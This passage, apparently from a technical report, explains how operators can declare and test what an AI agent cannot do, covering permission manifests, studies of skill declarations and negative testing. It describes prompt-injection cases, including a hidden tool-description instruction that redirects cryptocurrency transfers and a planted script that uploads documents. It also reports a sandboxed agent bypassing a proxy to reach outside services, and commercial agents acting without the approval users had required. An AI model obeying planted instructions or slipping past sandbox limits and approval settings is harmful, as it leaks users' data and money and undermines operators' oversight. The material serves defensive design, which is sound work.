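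Permission to run shell commands undoes much of this work, because a shell can also perform most of the actions in the vocabulary. As the UT Austin example of the private keys showed, a rule on one tool does not prevent the same action through the shell.

While testing their vocabulary for MCP servers, Bühler and colleagues had a program describe the same servers in Android's permission vocabulary. Some of the servers used a command-line program called Android Debug Bridge to control a phone plugged into the computer. In Android's vocabulary, these servers seemed to need the phone's text messages, camera or location, but the correct entry was "execute commands", which covered all of those.

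If the agent must have a shell, each remaining absence needs a reason that also applies to the processes the shell starts, such as a container without a network connection. *SkillGuard* instead uses a second AI model to check the shell commands that its rules allow. The model analyzes each command and any scripts it calls, works out which finer permissions they need, and checks those against the manifest. In the paper's example, a skill for editing Word documents has permission to read files. An attacker adds an instruction to run what looks like a backup script but uploads the document to the attacker's server. The second model finds that the script needs to post data to the web, which the manifest does not list, and the system blocks it. This check is only as reliable as the model's ability to analyze code, although the system also blocks any command whose analysis fails.

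### Writing down the permissions, the absences and the evidence

After settling the vocabulary, the operator writes the allowed set, preferably after removing tools and credentials the agent does not need. Everything else in *V* is then implicitly absent. Listing an absence explicitly is logically redundant, but it gives the operator a place to record why the absence is expected and how to test for it.

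A missing capability deserves its own line in the manifest when a mistake about it could do serious harm or when its absence prevents a dangerous combination. A Model Context Protocol post on tool descriptions (2026) cites what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow instructions hidden in a document and send private data to whoever planted them. The invoice assistant already has the first two, because it reads private records and its invoices come from outsiders. Its operators should therefore protect the limit "cannot contact other hosts" most carefully.

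Four more fields make the record usable later:

- **Version.** A claim applies to one configuration. *Agent Skill Security* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating skills, includes the publisher's identity, digital signatures, version identifiers and dependencies in each skill's manifest. For a whole agent, the operator should add the model and the version of every server.
- **Date.** Without it, nobody can tell which log entries came after the inventory.
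- **Owner.** When an undeclared action turns up, somebody has to know whether the change was intentional.
- **Evidence.** This means the raw lists and the test results, not a summary of them.

*SkillGuard* lets each permission include its source, grant time and expiry time. Expiry times are especially useful for temporary access, which people tend to forget about.

### AgentBound: vocabulary, manifests and containers

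*AgentBound*, by Bühler and colleagues, automates much of this procedure for MCP servers. It consists of a vocabulary, a program that drafts manifests from source code, and a container that enforces them.

To build the vocabulary, the researchers searched for papers on applications of AI agents, kept 11 of the 23 they found and extracted 16 uses, such as medical reporting and route planning. They broke each use into technical actions and matched every action to the closest Android permission, because Android's system is mature and detailed. Since MCP servers run mainly on desktop computers, they then compared the result with macOS's permission system, dropping permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merging overlapping ones, such as precise and approximate location. Finally, they added environment variables, process management and the clipboard, which no use case required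 but which a system that denies everything by default has to cover.

The published vocabulary has 18 entries: three for files, four for the operating system, three for networks, four for devices such as the camera, and four for location, notifications and the clipboard. The evaluation, however, counts 17 per server. The researchers don't explain the difference. They may have merged writing and deleting files into one entry, which a footnote allows implementations to do. Merging them hardly affects the accuracy figures, but it prevents an operator from recording that a server can write files and cannot delete them.

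A manifest is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It contains a short English description of the server and a list of entries such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read`. Each entry names only an effect, such as reading files. When the server starts, the user specifies the resources, such as a particular folder for reading files or a particular address for outgoing network access. If the agent requests something the manifest does not cover, such as an environment variable, the enforcing software aborts.

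Developers can write the manifest themselves or start from a generated one. In the generator, a small model, GPT-5 mini, reads a server's code and documentation and drafts a manifest five times, giving a reason for every entry. The generator rejects drafts that leave out a reason or use an entry outside the vocabulary. A larger model, GPT-5, then merges the five drafts, with access to the code. The researchers applied this to 296 of the 300 most popular servers in a public directory; the other four did not download properly. Generating two sets of manifests, one in the researchers' own vocabulary and one in Android's, cost $99.25.

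The merge needs checking if the manifest is to record what the server cannot do. For the manifests that developers later accepted, the drafts typically had the same entries as the final version or more, and the merge removed extras such as running commands and capturing the screen. Each removal adds a claim that the server lacks that access. A human reviewer could start with the entries that appeared in at least one draft but not in the final manifest.

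For enforcement, each server runs in a Docker container, an isolated environment that includes only the folders and environment variables the user approved. A firewall blocks traffic to all but the approved hosts. The researchers implemented fine-grained control for these three kinds of access, which are the most common. For now, access to devices such as cameras is all-or-nothing. The container installs the server's software before it applies the network restrictions, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access.

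The container slows operations only slightly. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds per operation on macOS and 0.29 on Linux, plus up to about 0.4 seconds when a server starts.

### How accurate the generated manifests were

The researchers sent generated manifests to the developers of 96 servers and report that 80.9% were correct without changes. That figure is based on the 21 developers who reached a decision, of whom 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it. Another four were still discussing theirs, and 71 never replied. The objections described in the paper concern excess access, such as a manifest that listed file reading for a server that only used web services. No developer pointed out a missing entry, but this is weak evidence that nothing was missing, because a developer can easily spot a superfluous entry but would have to think through the whole program to find an omitted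 one.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 of these servers, 24 each, which took about 20 minutes per server. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.4%).

That percentage overstates the generator's skill, because most servers don't need most kinds of access, and kinds like Bluetooth or the microphone are easy to leave off the list. Among the 296 generated manifests, 83.1% include outgoing network access, 79.6% reading environment variables, 74.1% reading files and 49.3% writing them, while the rest are much rarer. A typical server therefore needs perhaps three or four of the 17 kinds. By a rough calculation from these frequencies, someone who listed only the three most common kinds for every server would get about 90% of the entries right without reading any code.

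The results look worse when counted by whole manifest. Of the 48 manifests, 28 matched the human version exactly and 20 had at least one error. The paper classes 23 of the 29 wrong entries as omissions, which in a record of absence are false claims that the server lacks some access. The other six entries were superfluous and can account for at most six of the 20 faulty manifests, so at least 14 manifests, more than a quarter of the total, contained a false claim of absence.

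The reported *recall*, the share of necessary entries that the generator found, is 0.96. This does not fit these numbers, because 23 omissions at that recall would mean that the average server needs about 12 kinds of access. Either the researchers calculated recall in an unusual way or one of the figures is wrong. The human manifests are also an imperfect reference, since only one person examined each server.

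Even so, the generator is useful for first drafts, which is how the researchers present it. Its omissions are a reason to test each absence before relying on it. People also leave things out when they publish descriptions of their own skills.

### Misuse within the declared limits

The researchers also tested the container on malicious servers. They wrote one that tried to steal a private key. With only the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with full restrictions it could not read the key. They also used a public collection of ten deliberately vulnerable servers. The container stopped the attacks in six and part of those in a seventh.

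Two attacks from another collection got through even though the container worked as designed. In the first, a server that tells the time had a hidden instruction in its tool description telling the model to send cryptocurrency transfers through an address the attacker chose. The model made those transfers with a different server's tool. The time server stayed within its declared limits, and the transfer tool contacted only a service it was allowed to use. In the second, the attacker put database commands in ordinary input to a messaging server, which passed them on through the database connection it needs to work. Both attacks stayed inside *D*, so comparing the manifest with the log would not have revealed them.

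A narrower vocabulary could catch the first attack if it included the recipients of transfers. But a manifest with an entry for every acceptable payment would amount to a second payment system, so most operators will need a separate check for cases like this.

### What other formats can record about absence

Several other formats describe what an agent or its parts can do. They serve different purposes, and an action they leave out may still be possible.

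| Format | How an author can record an absence | What makes the claim hold |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBound manifest | By leaving the entry out | A container |
| SkillGuard manifest | By leaving the entry out, or with an explicit "deny" | A check before each tool call |
| MCP tool annotations | By marking a tool "read-only", for example | Nothing beyond the server's own statement |
| Agent card | No general way | Nothing |
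| AI bill of materials | For components only, if the issuer declares the list complete | Nothing |
| Product permission settings | With a deny rule | The agent software, for the routes it controls |
| Website's manifest for agents | With a prohibition on an action or page element | The visiting agent's cooperation |

**MCP tool annotations** are four optional hints that a server attaches to each tool. They state whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside a closed environment. Each hint defaults to the riskier value, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes and reach outside systems. This suits a record of what a system cannot do, because a missing annotation is never treated as a claim that the tool is harmless. But a server can mark a tool as read-only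 even when the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol tells clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

An **agent card** is a file that lists an agent's skills for other agents under the Agent2Agent protocol. The agent may also have skills that the card doesn't list. An **AI bill of materials** lists the parts of a system, such as models, datasets and software packages. One widely used format, CycloneDX, lets the issuer declare that a list of parts is complete. That declaration would support a claim that a certain package is absent, but not a claim that the system can't send mail, since many different parts could do that.

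**SkillGuard** has the broadest vocabulary of the formats here, with entries for secrets, starting sub-agents, loading text into the model's context and changing the permission rules. Pan and colleagues criticise *AgentBound* for attaching permissions to servers, which leaves out instructions, memory and delegation between skills. To test their vocabulary, they read 1,260 published skills and recorded every object that an agent following the text would act on. All but one of the 1,408 objects fitted an existing entry. This shows that the vocabulary is large enough for the actions described in the skills' text, but the test did not cover undisclosed actions in their scripts.

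In a test with 50 skills and three agents, *SkillGuard* cut the success rate of attacks hidden in plausible instructions from 35.3% to 20.7%, and that of blunt attacks from 36.7% to 18.0%. Some of the remaining attacks may have succeeded because the test software automatically approved everything that a skill's manifest declared, when a careful user might have refused some of it. The researchers also concluded that some high-risk permissions need lists of acceptable values, which again means specifying them at the resource level. One of the agents, Codex CLI, completed 32 of 41 legitimate tasks with *SkillGuard* and 40 without it.

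An operator should test **product permission settings** before copying them into a manifest, because a setting that is off is a reason to expect that the AI lacks access but doesn't confirm it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval", and Claude created an email draft without asking. The call record showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser, and the agent used it to open Gmail, which required approval elsewhere in the product. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but old ones kept it when a user reopened them. These products change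 quickly and may behave differently by now.

A **website's manifest for agents** states what the site's owner wants agents to do and not do. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* proposes a format in which each rule specifies an action such as clicking, an element of the page, and whether agents may perform that action on it. A rule can also set a rate limit or require human approval. Owners can add instructions in plain language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users. The file can't stop an agent that ignores it. An operator can copy the prohibitions into the agent's own record, but each one counts as something the agent cannot do only if the operator has a control that enforces it.

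### What a signature adds

Some developers have proposed signing statements of what an agent cannot do. *agentic-identity*, a software library that gives AI agents cryptographic identities, defines a record called a "negative capability proof", which a comment in the code describes as "cryptographic evidence that an agent CANNOT do something". The record names the agent and the action, gives a reason and some evidence, and ends with a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents that changes if anyone alters them) and a digital signature.

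The library accepts five reasons why an agent cannot take an action. The action may be missing from the agent's "ceiling", which is the list of everything it may ever do, or from the ceilings of all the agents it descends from. Someone may have excluded the action when creating the agent, or the action may not exist at all. Finally, someone may have voluntarily declared the action impossible, in which case the evidence is a reference to that declaration.

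In the other cases too, the evidence consists mainly of the issuer's own lists. A verifier can confirm that a particular key signed the record, that nobody has changed it since, and that the action is missing from the list. None of these checks covers the agent's tools, network or credentials. For example, the invoice assistant might have a signed proof that it cannot send mail, because mail is not in its ceiling. If an administrator then installs a shell on a machine where Outlook is signed in, the assistant can send mail even though the signature is still valid.

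*The Constitutional AI Protocol (CAP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual proposal with no standing as a standard, describes a signed document that outsiders can query to find out which prohibitions an agent's control software is enforcing. An investigator could match a hash in the document to the policy loaded at the time. Unlike the "negative capability proof", this would connect the claim to a real configuration. The document would still cover only actions that pass through the control software, and the agent in Greenberg's story sent its mail by a route that no mail tool controlled.

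Signing a manifest is worthwhile because it shows who vouched for the claims and prevents anyone from editing the record undetected after an incident. The optional expiry date in *agentic-identity* is sensible because an old claim of absence is weaker evidence than a recent one.

### The invoice assistant's manifest

The manifest below covers the eight actions in the assistant's vocabulary, of which two are allowed and six are absent. Its layout follows no particular standard, and the names and dates are invented.

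```yaml
system: invoice-assistant 3.2 (model and server versions in inventory-12)
checked: 2026-12-01
owner: payments platform team
allowed:
  read_files: invoice folder only
  contact_listed_host: accounting.example, port 443
absent:
  contact_other_hosts: {reason: "firewall blocks all other traffic", test: "connect to outside addresses by name and by number"}
  write_files: {reason: "all folders are read-only", test: "create a file in every folder"}
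  delete_files: {reason: "all folders are read-only", test: "delete a dummy invoice"}
  run_commands: {reason: "no shell tool or shell program in the container", test: "try to start a harmless command through each tool"}
  read_credentials: {reason: "login kept outside; files scanned on arrival", test: "submit an invoice containing a dummy password"}
  send_mail: {reason: "no mail tool; account has no right to send", test: "ask the accounting service to email a document"}
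evidence: raw tool, resource and credential lists; firewall rules; test output
```

The assistant has to log in to the accounting service, but it can do so without reading the password if the operators place a small program outside the container that adds the login to each request. The claim that the assistant cannot read credentials is weaker for other passwords and keys. A scanner recognises these by their format, so it will probably miss an employee's spreadsheet note such as "the code is the name of my dog".

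The line about mail would be easy to get wrong because many accounting services can email invoices and payment reminders on a customer's behalf. If the assistant's account has that right, it can send mail through the one host it is allowed to contact, even with no mail tool, no shell and a firewall that blocks every mail server. Neither the tool list nor the firewall rules would reveal this. Only the account's rights at the accounting service can prevent it, so the test checks those rights.

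## How accurately published declarations describe the software

The operators of the invoice assistant wrote its manifest themselves, but when they add a tool or skill that somebody else published, they will probably start from the publisher's account of what it does. That account may leave out something the software can do (an *under-declaration*) or list something it cannot do or does not need (an *over-declaration*). Copying an under-declaration into a record of absence makes the record false. Copying an over-declaration does less harm, though the software could later start using the extra access without contradicting the record.

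### Phone apps that asked for too much

The older evidence comes from Android, where in 2011 an app had to declare all its permissions before the user installed it. For *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to check whether apps needed the permissions they requested. Google's documentation gave the permission requirements of only 78 methods in Android's programming interface, so the researchers modified Android to log every permission check, ran generated tests against the interface, and found 1,259 methods that require a permission. Stowaway lists the calls a compiled app makes, looks up the permissions those calls need, and compares them with the ones the app requests.

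Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) for requesting at least one permission they did not need. A separate hand review of 40 apps found that 3 of Stowaway's 42 warnings were wrong. Among apps whose code Stowaway could fully follow, more than half of those with unneeded permissions had only one.

Developer confusion caused most of the errors that the researchers could explain. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which takes the picture with its own permission. Some developers had copied bad advice from message boards. Developers also had a reason to request unneeded permissions on purpose, because an update that requested new ones would not install automatically.

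Felt and colleagues did not look for under-declaration and mostly did not need to, because Android checked permissions in a system process that apps could not bypass. An app that left out the camera permission, for example, could not operate the camera directly. Pandey and colleagues report that developers of browser extensions and of skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant also mostly asked for more permissions than they needed, though they give no rates for either.

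### How the study of 6,309 agent skills worked

Pandey and colleagues found that the opposite error was more common in agent skills. Their October 2026 study covers 3,947 skills from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from another marketplace, ClawHub, by 2,392 publishers in all. They sampled by popularity, leaving out the most popular skills, which others already scrutinise, and those that nobody installs. The results therefore describe skills of middling popularity, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates for either marketplace as a whole.

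The analysis had two automated phases. In the first, an AI model read every file in each skill and labelled the kinds of access it found evidence for, such as running shell commands or connecting to the network. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the other 518. In the second phase, an agent ran all but three of the skills once each in a sandbox that recorded processes, tool calls and network traffic. For most of these skills, a model from a different company then assessed the recording.

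Human reviewers read every file in 140 skills drawn at random from those the scanner had judged benign, and found none that were malicious. A second review, of 410 skills from one marketplace, was still in progress when the researchers wrote the paper. Both reviews concern malice, and the researchers report no comparable human check of the access labels, on which all the figures about declarations depend.

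### What the skills declared

The declarations come from `allowed-tools`, the optional pre-approval field in the header of a skill's main file. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could read, only 770 (12.7%) listed any tools.

A skill that leaves its tools field blank may still need tools, so an operator should record the blank as "unknown". *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills for research work. It reports that 100 of the skills fill in the field and 94 of those list a shell, and it warns against concluding anything about the other 63.

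For the 770 skills that declared any tools, Pandey and colleagues compared the declarations with the access their model had inferred, using the five kinds of access that both vocabularies can express. They found that 457 declarations (59%) understated the skill's access and 304 (39%) overstated it. These groups overlap because a declaration can omit the shell and also list file reading that the skill never uses.

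| Declaration | Skills | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Understated only | 300 | The skill looks narrower than it is, but the agent still asks before using the omitted tools |
| Overstated only | 147 | The agent stops asking about tools the skill does not need |
| Both | 157 | Both of these |
| Matched | 166 | None |

Overstatement is the error that changes what the agent may do. Suppose a skill for formatting tables needs only to read files but also lists the shell. While the skill's approval is in force, an instruction planted in a document could get the agent to run a command without prompting the user. If the skill had not listed the shell, the user would have had a chance to refuse. An operator's own rules can limit the damage. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules and rules that require a prompt both override the field in Claude Code.

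For a record of what a system cannot do, under-declaration matters more than over-declaration. Skill authors under-declared shell commands and network connections by a wide margin, while they tended to over-declare file reading. The researchers suggest that people list access they can easily name and overlook the more diffuse kinds. A skill's header therefore gives the weakest evidence for "no shell" and "no network", the two absences an operator would most like to rely on.

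Skills on ClawHub declared tools more often than skills on skillsmp (17.7% against 9.9%), but ClawHub's declarations were more often understated (88% against 31%). The combined rate of understatement, 59%, is therefore far from the rate on either marketplace and would change with the mix of skills in the sample.

It is unclear whether understatement was the more common error on skillsmp. The percentages imply that about 340 of ClawHub's 388 declaring skills understated their access, so only about 48 did not. Since 147 skills overstated their access without understating any of it, at least 99 of those must have been on skillsmp, where about 117 skills understated theirs. If 20 of these 117 also overstated their access, overstatement was more common there. The paper doesn't give the breakdown needed to determine this.

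### Why credential access cannot be declared

The header defined by the Agent Skills specification has no suitable field for credentials. Its six fields are a name, a description, a licence, compatibility notes, free-form metadata and the list of pre-approved tools. An author can list a tool that reads files, but has no standard way to declare that a skill reads an access token from the environment. The compatibility field accepts up to 500 characters of prose, and one example in the specification uses it to note that a skill needs internet access. Because such notes are free text, software cannot reliably check them against what the skill's scripts do.

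Pandey and colleagues therefore left credentials and environment variables out of the comparison, since including them would have made every skill that uses them look dishonest. A skill could thus count as a match while reading passwords it had no way to declare, so the 22% match rate is more generous than it appears. The model found evidence of credential access in 13% of all the skills, and 397 skills combined it with network access, which could let them send a password out. Four proposals to add fields for credentials and other access were open in the specification's public repository in August 2026.

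### How enforcement affects what authors declare

The difference between Android apps and agent skills plausibly comes from what happens when a declaration omits something. An Android developer who forgot a permission found out during testing, because the call failed. Requesting unneeded permissions caused no such failure, so they stayed in the declaration. A skill's author who leaves the shell off the list of tools sees nothing go wrong, because the list doesn't restrict what the skill can use. In Claude Code, listing a tool pre-approves it, but according to Anthropic that approval lasts only until the user's next message. At most, an omission leads to a confirmation prompt, which the user has to deal with rather than the author.

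Calling these omissions dishonest would often be unfair. An author may leave out the shell so that the user has to approve each shell command, which is the correct and more cautious choice in that case. The omission counts as an under-declaration only because the comparison treats the field as a full inventory.

In Claude Code, the `disallowed-tools` field in a skill's header removes the listed tools while the skill is active. This is close to an enforced negative declaration, but the restriction ends when the user sends their next message. The field is also not one of the six standard fields, and uploading a skill with a non-standard field to Anthropic's web app fails with an error.

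The enforcement explanation fits the evidence, but comparing two kinds of software cannot prove it. The studies also used different methods. Felt's team worked from tested rules about which call needs which permission, while the skills study relied on a model's reading of files. A better test would introduce enforcement for skills and see whether authors' declarations improved. SkillGuard, the permission system described earlier, would make this possible because it asks the user whenever a skill needs access that its manifest omits, so an author who forgot an entry would hear complaints. Pan and colleagues measured how well the system stopped attacks and whether agents still completed their tasks, but not how it affected authors, which is still unknown.

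### What running the skills added

The sandbox runs showed much less access than the files suggested. As described earlier, half of the skills could run shell commands, but only one in twelve (518 skills) did so during the runs. The recordings also showed 344 skills reading credentials and 286 making outgoing requests. Of the 770 skills with declarations, 91 used at least one of the comparable kinds of access during their run, and 54 of those used a kind they had not declared.

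Pandey and colleagues treat these counts as lower bounds because a single session runs only a few of the paths through a skill's code. For example, a skill may contact a server only when the user asks for a currency conversion, and the test task may not have involved one. The reviewers also found a family of skills with a setup script that would permanently change the agent's configuration. The agent never ran the script because no other file in those skills mentions it.

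There is also an error in the other direction, because the agent may open a shell for a task whatever the skill tells it to do. A *control run*, the same task without the skill, would show which actions the skill had added, but most of the skills had none. The researchers instead discarded any process or tool name that appeared in at least half of all the runs, which removes only the agent's most common actions. In a smaller group of skills with control runs, the agent used the shell and read environment variables in every control run.

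This casts some doubt on the shell figure. The paper counts 518 skills with shell use, 518 with environment reads and 518 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 read in the first phase. If these are the same 518 skills, and they are the group that had control runs, then "one in twelve" reflects how the researchers tested that group and is almost no evidence about the skills. We can only suspect this, because the paper doesn't identify the group. The count is still a safe lower bound on what happened in the sessions, but it may overstate what the skills themselves caused. The same problem affects the 54 skills that appeared to exceed their declarations.

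### How far the results can be trusted

The static comparison is stronger evidence than the sandbox runs, but it also has weaknesses. The model wrote its access labels as free text, producing 70 variants that the researchers later sorted into 11 groups. They describe the counts for rare labels as only indicative. When they rescanned 89 skills, the verdict on malice was the same in 84% of cases, and most of the changes were among skills already under suspicion. They did not publish how often the access labels stayed the same.

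One publisher contributed 266 of the skills, and 19 contributed more than 20 each. Skills by the same publisher probably share a template and its mistakes, so 770 declarations provide less independent evidence than they would if each came from a different publisher. The problem is worse on skillsmp, where publishers averaged 4.1 skills in the sample, than on ClawHub, where they averaged 1.7.

Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner. The company benefits if readers conclude that declarations are unreliable and that files should be scanned instead. The authors disclose this conflict and say that no third party has evaluated the scanner. They have not released the scan reports or the prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. The finding that few skills declare any tools still depends little on the scanner, because anyone can count filled-in fields.

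### Other comparisons of skills and servers

A larger study of skills also found more undeclared access than unused declarations, though by a smaller margin. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) examined 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and sorted both declared and actual behaviour into 29 kinds of access. Of the 250,706 mismatches they found, 135,187 (54%) were undeclared access and the rest were declarations that the skill never used. At least 80% of the skills had a mismatch, or 91% by a broader count.

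Those rates are high partly because Wu and colleagues treated each skill's metadata, including its plain-English description, as its declaration, and few people think to write that a skill for editing spreadsheets reads files. They also analyzed the skills without running them, and for 13.9% of the mismatches in access, the analysis software inferred the access without pointing to a specific place in the files.

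The researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, also tried to separate carelessness from malice. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. This split is only a rough guide, because the people who reviewed 150 mismatches checked the extraction of access but not the judgments of intent. The differences between kinds of access are more useful to an operator. The classifier judged 56% of undeclared credential access to be hostile, compared with 10% of undeclared file access, so if a skill has both, the credential access deserves attention first.

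*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 17,030 MCP server tools with their code and flagged 1,907 (11.2%) as inconsistent. More than a third of the servers had at least one such tool. The most common error, found in 35.4% of the flagged cases, was describing functions that the code lacked. Undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere, appeared in 24.8%.

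Nothing enforces these descriptions either, so a lack of enforcement does not always lead to omission. The author's incentives probably matter too. A model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so a tool described as doing more may get chosen more often. Some authors may also describe functions they still plan to write. But an author has no similar reason to advertise that a weather tool stores the user's search history.

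Shi and colleagues validated their checker more thoroughly than the other teams. The checker asks a model whether a tool's description and code agree, asks again whether they disagree, and resolves any conflict with a third question. On 400 real tools that people had labelled, the first question alone caught only 47% of the mismatches. The second caught all of them but raised many false alarms. An inventory that relies on asking a model a single question may therefore depend heavily on that question's wording.

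The full method caught 97% of the mismatches in that sample, but half of the sample consisted of tools it had already flagged. Among all the tools, about eight passed for each one it flagged, so even a low miss rate could leave many mismatches undetected. The reviewers found 5 mismatches among 200 tools that had passed. Scaling this up to all the tools suggests that the checker finds about 83% of mismatches and that about 13% of the tools have one. Both estimates are rough because they rely on only five missed cases.

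*SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of 10,240 MCP servers, about 13% of which had undocumented high-risk operations. The resemblance to the per-tool rate is a coincidence, because that comparison counted servers and ignored exaggerated claims. *SkillProbe*'s own audit failed over 90% of the popular ClawHub skills it tested, but it also checked for malicious code and risky dependencies, so that figure doesn't show how many skills had inaccurate declarations.

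MCP tool authors use optional safety hints, such as "read-only", unevenly. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers and found that 58.8% of tools on the servers that responded were missing hints. In a census of 98,291 tools, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 65.8% had a hint indicating whether they were destructive. But most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive hint irrelevant, and only 12.9% of all tools had one that applied. A single publisher supplied a large part of the total. The researchers did not call any of the tools, so the census does not show how often the read-only claims are true.

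Pandey and colleagues propose, but have not built, a system in which a marketplace or an independent assessor writes the declaration instead of the skill's author. The assessor would examine the files, list the evidence for each kind of access and tie the result to one version of the skill. This would remove the influence of the author's incentives, and an operator could use the findings to fill in the allowed part of a manifest. Operators would still need to test for access missing from the declaration, because the assessor can overlook something in the files, and a skill that downloads other software without specifying a fixed version can change after the assessment.

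## Testing and proving that access is absent

The invoice assistant's manifest lists six actions as absent, and so far the main support for each is a short reason the operators wrote beside it. They can look for better evidence by asking the agent, attempting each action, analysing the rules that control access, or building the environment so that no route to the action exists. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, although even a mathematical proof depends on assumptions that somebody has to check in another way.

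In terms of the five sets, *R*, the system's reach, must have no member in *N*, the actions claimed absent. Attempts can disprove this but not establish it, because a failed one leaves open whether another route would have worked. Analysis and construction approach the problem from the opposite side. They aim to find a set *U* that contains all of *R*, so that

*O* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *U*.

If *U* and *N* have no member in common, the record is correct, even for actions that nobody tried. The hard part is making sure that *U* contains *R*.

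### Asking the agent or reading its prompt

When an operator asks an agent whether it can send mail, the model bases its answer on its prompt, its list of tools and what it learned in training about similar systems. It does not inspect the firewall, so its answer can understate or overstate its access. The prompts in Anthropic's July incidents ruled out internet access that the models had, while the models that Alam and colleagues tested often claimed privileges that no tool offered. A refusal such as "I can't do that" is also ambiguous, since the model may lack a tool or may only consider the request improper.

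A prompt is evidence of what its author believed when writing it. If the operator copies the same belief into the record and then checks the record by asking the agent, the agent will probably repeat its prompt, and the prompt, the record and the agent's answer will agree even if all three are wrong.

Asking the assistant whether it has access is still worth a few minutes, because a "yes" gives the operator something to test. For example, the assistant might mention a `notify` tool that nobody remembers installing. If the assistant says "no", the entry should stay marked as untested.

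### Attempting each action

A *negative test* attempts something that should fail. The table gives one for each absence in the assistant's manifest. The operators use stand-ins, such as their own server and mailbox, so that an unexpected success does no damage.

| Claimed absence | Attempt | Expected failure | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact other hosts | Connect to the operators' own outside server, by name and by number | Both connections fail and the server logs nothing | The same script reaches the server from an unrestricted machine |
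| Write files | Create an empty file in every visible folder, including temporary ones | A "read-only" error, and no new file | The same call creates a file in a writable copy of the container |
| Delete files | Delete a dummy invoice | An error, and the invoice is still there | The same call deletes the invoice in the writable copy |
| Run commands | Use each tool to try to start a program that prints the date | No program starts | The same call prints the date in a container with a shell |
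| Read credentials | Submit an invoice containing a dummy password, then try to read it | The scanner removes the file before the assistant can open it | An ordinary invoice arrives and opens |
| Send mail | Ask the accounting service to email a document to a test mailbox | The service refuses, and the mailbox stays empty | An account with the right to send gets the document through |

A *positive control*, a term from laboratory science, is a run of the same probe in conditions where it should succeed. Suppose a script tries to reach the outside server and fails. The firewall may have blocked it, the server may have been off, or the address may have had a typo. If the same script gets through from an unrestricted machine a minute later, the last two explanations become unlikely.

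The operators should record how each attempt failed. A connection to a hostname can fail only because the container cannot look up names, while a connection to an IP address succeeds. After each attempt to write or delete a file, they should also check the folder, because a tool can report an error after making the change.

The probes have to run from the agent's own process. Operating systems attach rights to processes, so two programs on one machine can have different user accounts, folders, network rules and environment variables. An administrator who logs in to the machine and fails to reach the internet has tested only that session. The agent's process may still be able to reach the internet through a proxy setting. MCP servers and sub-agents need separate probes for the same reason. A server, for example, can easily run outside the container that confines the agent.

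It also helps to send the tool calls in these tests directly rather than through the model. If the model had to decide whether to make each call, a failed test might show only that it chose not to. One attempt per route is usually enough to test a fixed rule, such as a firewall's, but testing a claim about a model's own ability takes many attempts.

A blocked attempt should leave an entry in the log. If it doesn't, the operators have found a gap in their monitoring, which may matter more than the test result.

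### Having an agent search for routes

A fixed list of tests cannot cover routes that its author never thought of. One remedy is to have a capable agent look for them. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this for access to information. Staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all outside network access and left open only internal proxies to language models.

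The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of the employee running it, described part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of its research. It got much of this from ordinary configuration details. One request to the permitted model service also returned more than a thousand model names, which revealed what the institute had been working on. The operator of a similar sandbox could truthfully have recorded "cannot browse the web" but not "cannot learn who runs this system".

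Staff tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same facts. When they added a proxy to hide internal addresses, the agent bypassed it and connected directly to external services, which again revealed the institute's name. AISI describes the network block as an initial setting, so this connection may not have breached it. Either way, staff learned of the route only because an agent was looking for one.

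The researchers had asked this agent to explore, so the result does not show how often agents explore unprompted. That hardly matters to a tester, since a route is part of *R* whether or not anyone uses it. A bigger problem is that an agent may recognise a test even after testers remove every identifying detail, because, as AISI points out, an unusually empty environment can itself be a clue.

### Whether a right can ever spread

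To bound everything an agent could do, the operator has to reason about the access rules themselves. This is complicated because some rules let users change other rules, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara and file X. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) stated this question mathematically in *Protection in Operating Systems*.

They describe a system by an *access matrix*, which has a row for every subject, such as a process, and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. In their example, a process called Sam creates two files and lets another process, Joe, execute one and read the other:

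| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | own | own |
| **Joe** | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. Each one checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of steps, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. In this example, a file's owner can give others the right to read, write or execute it, but no command transfers ownership.

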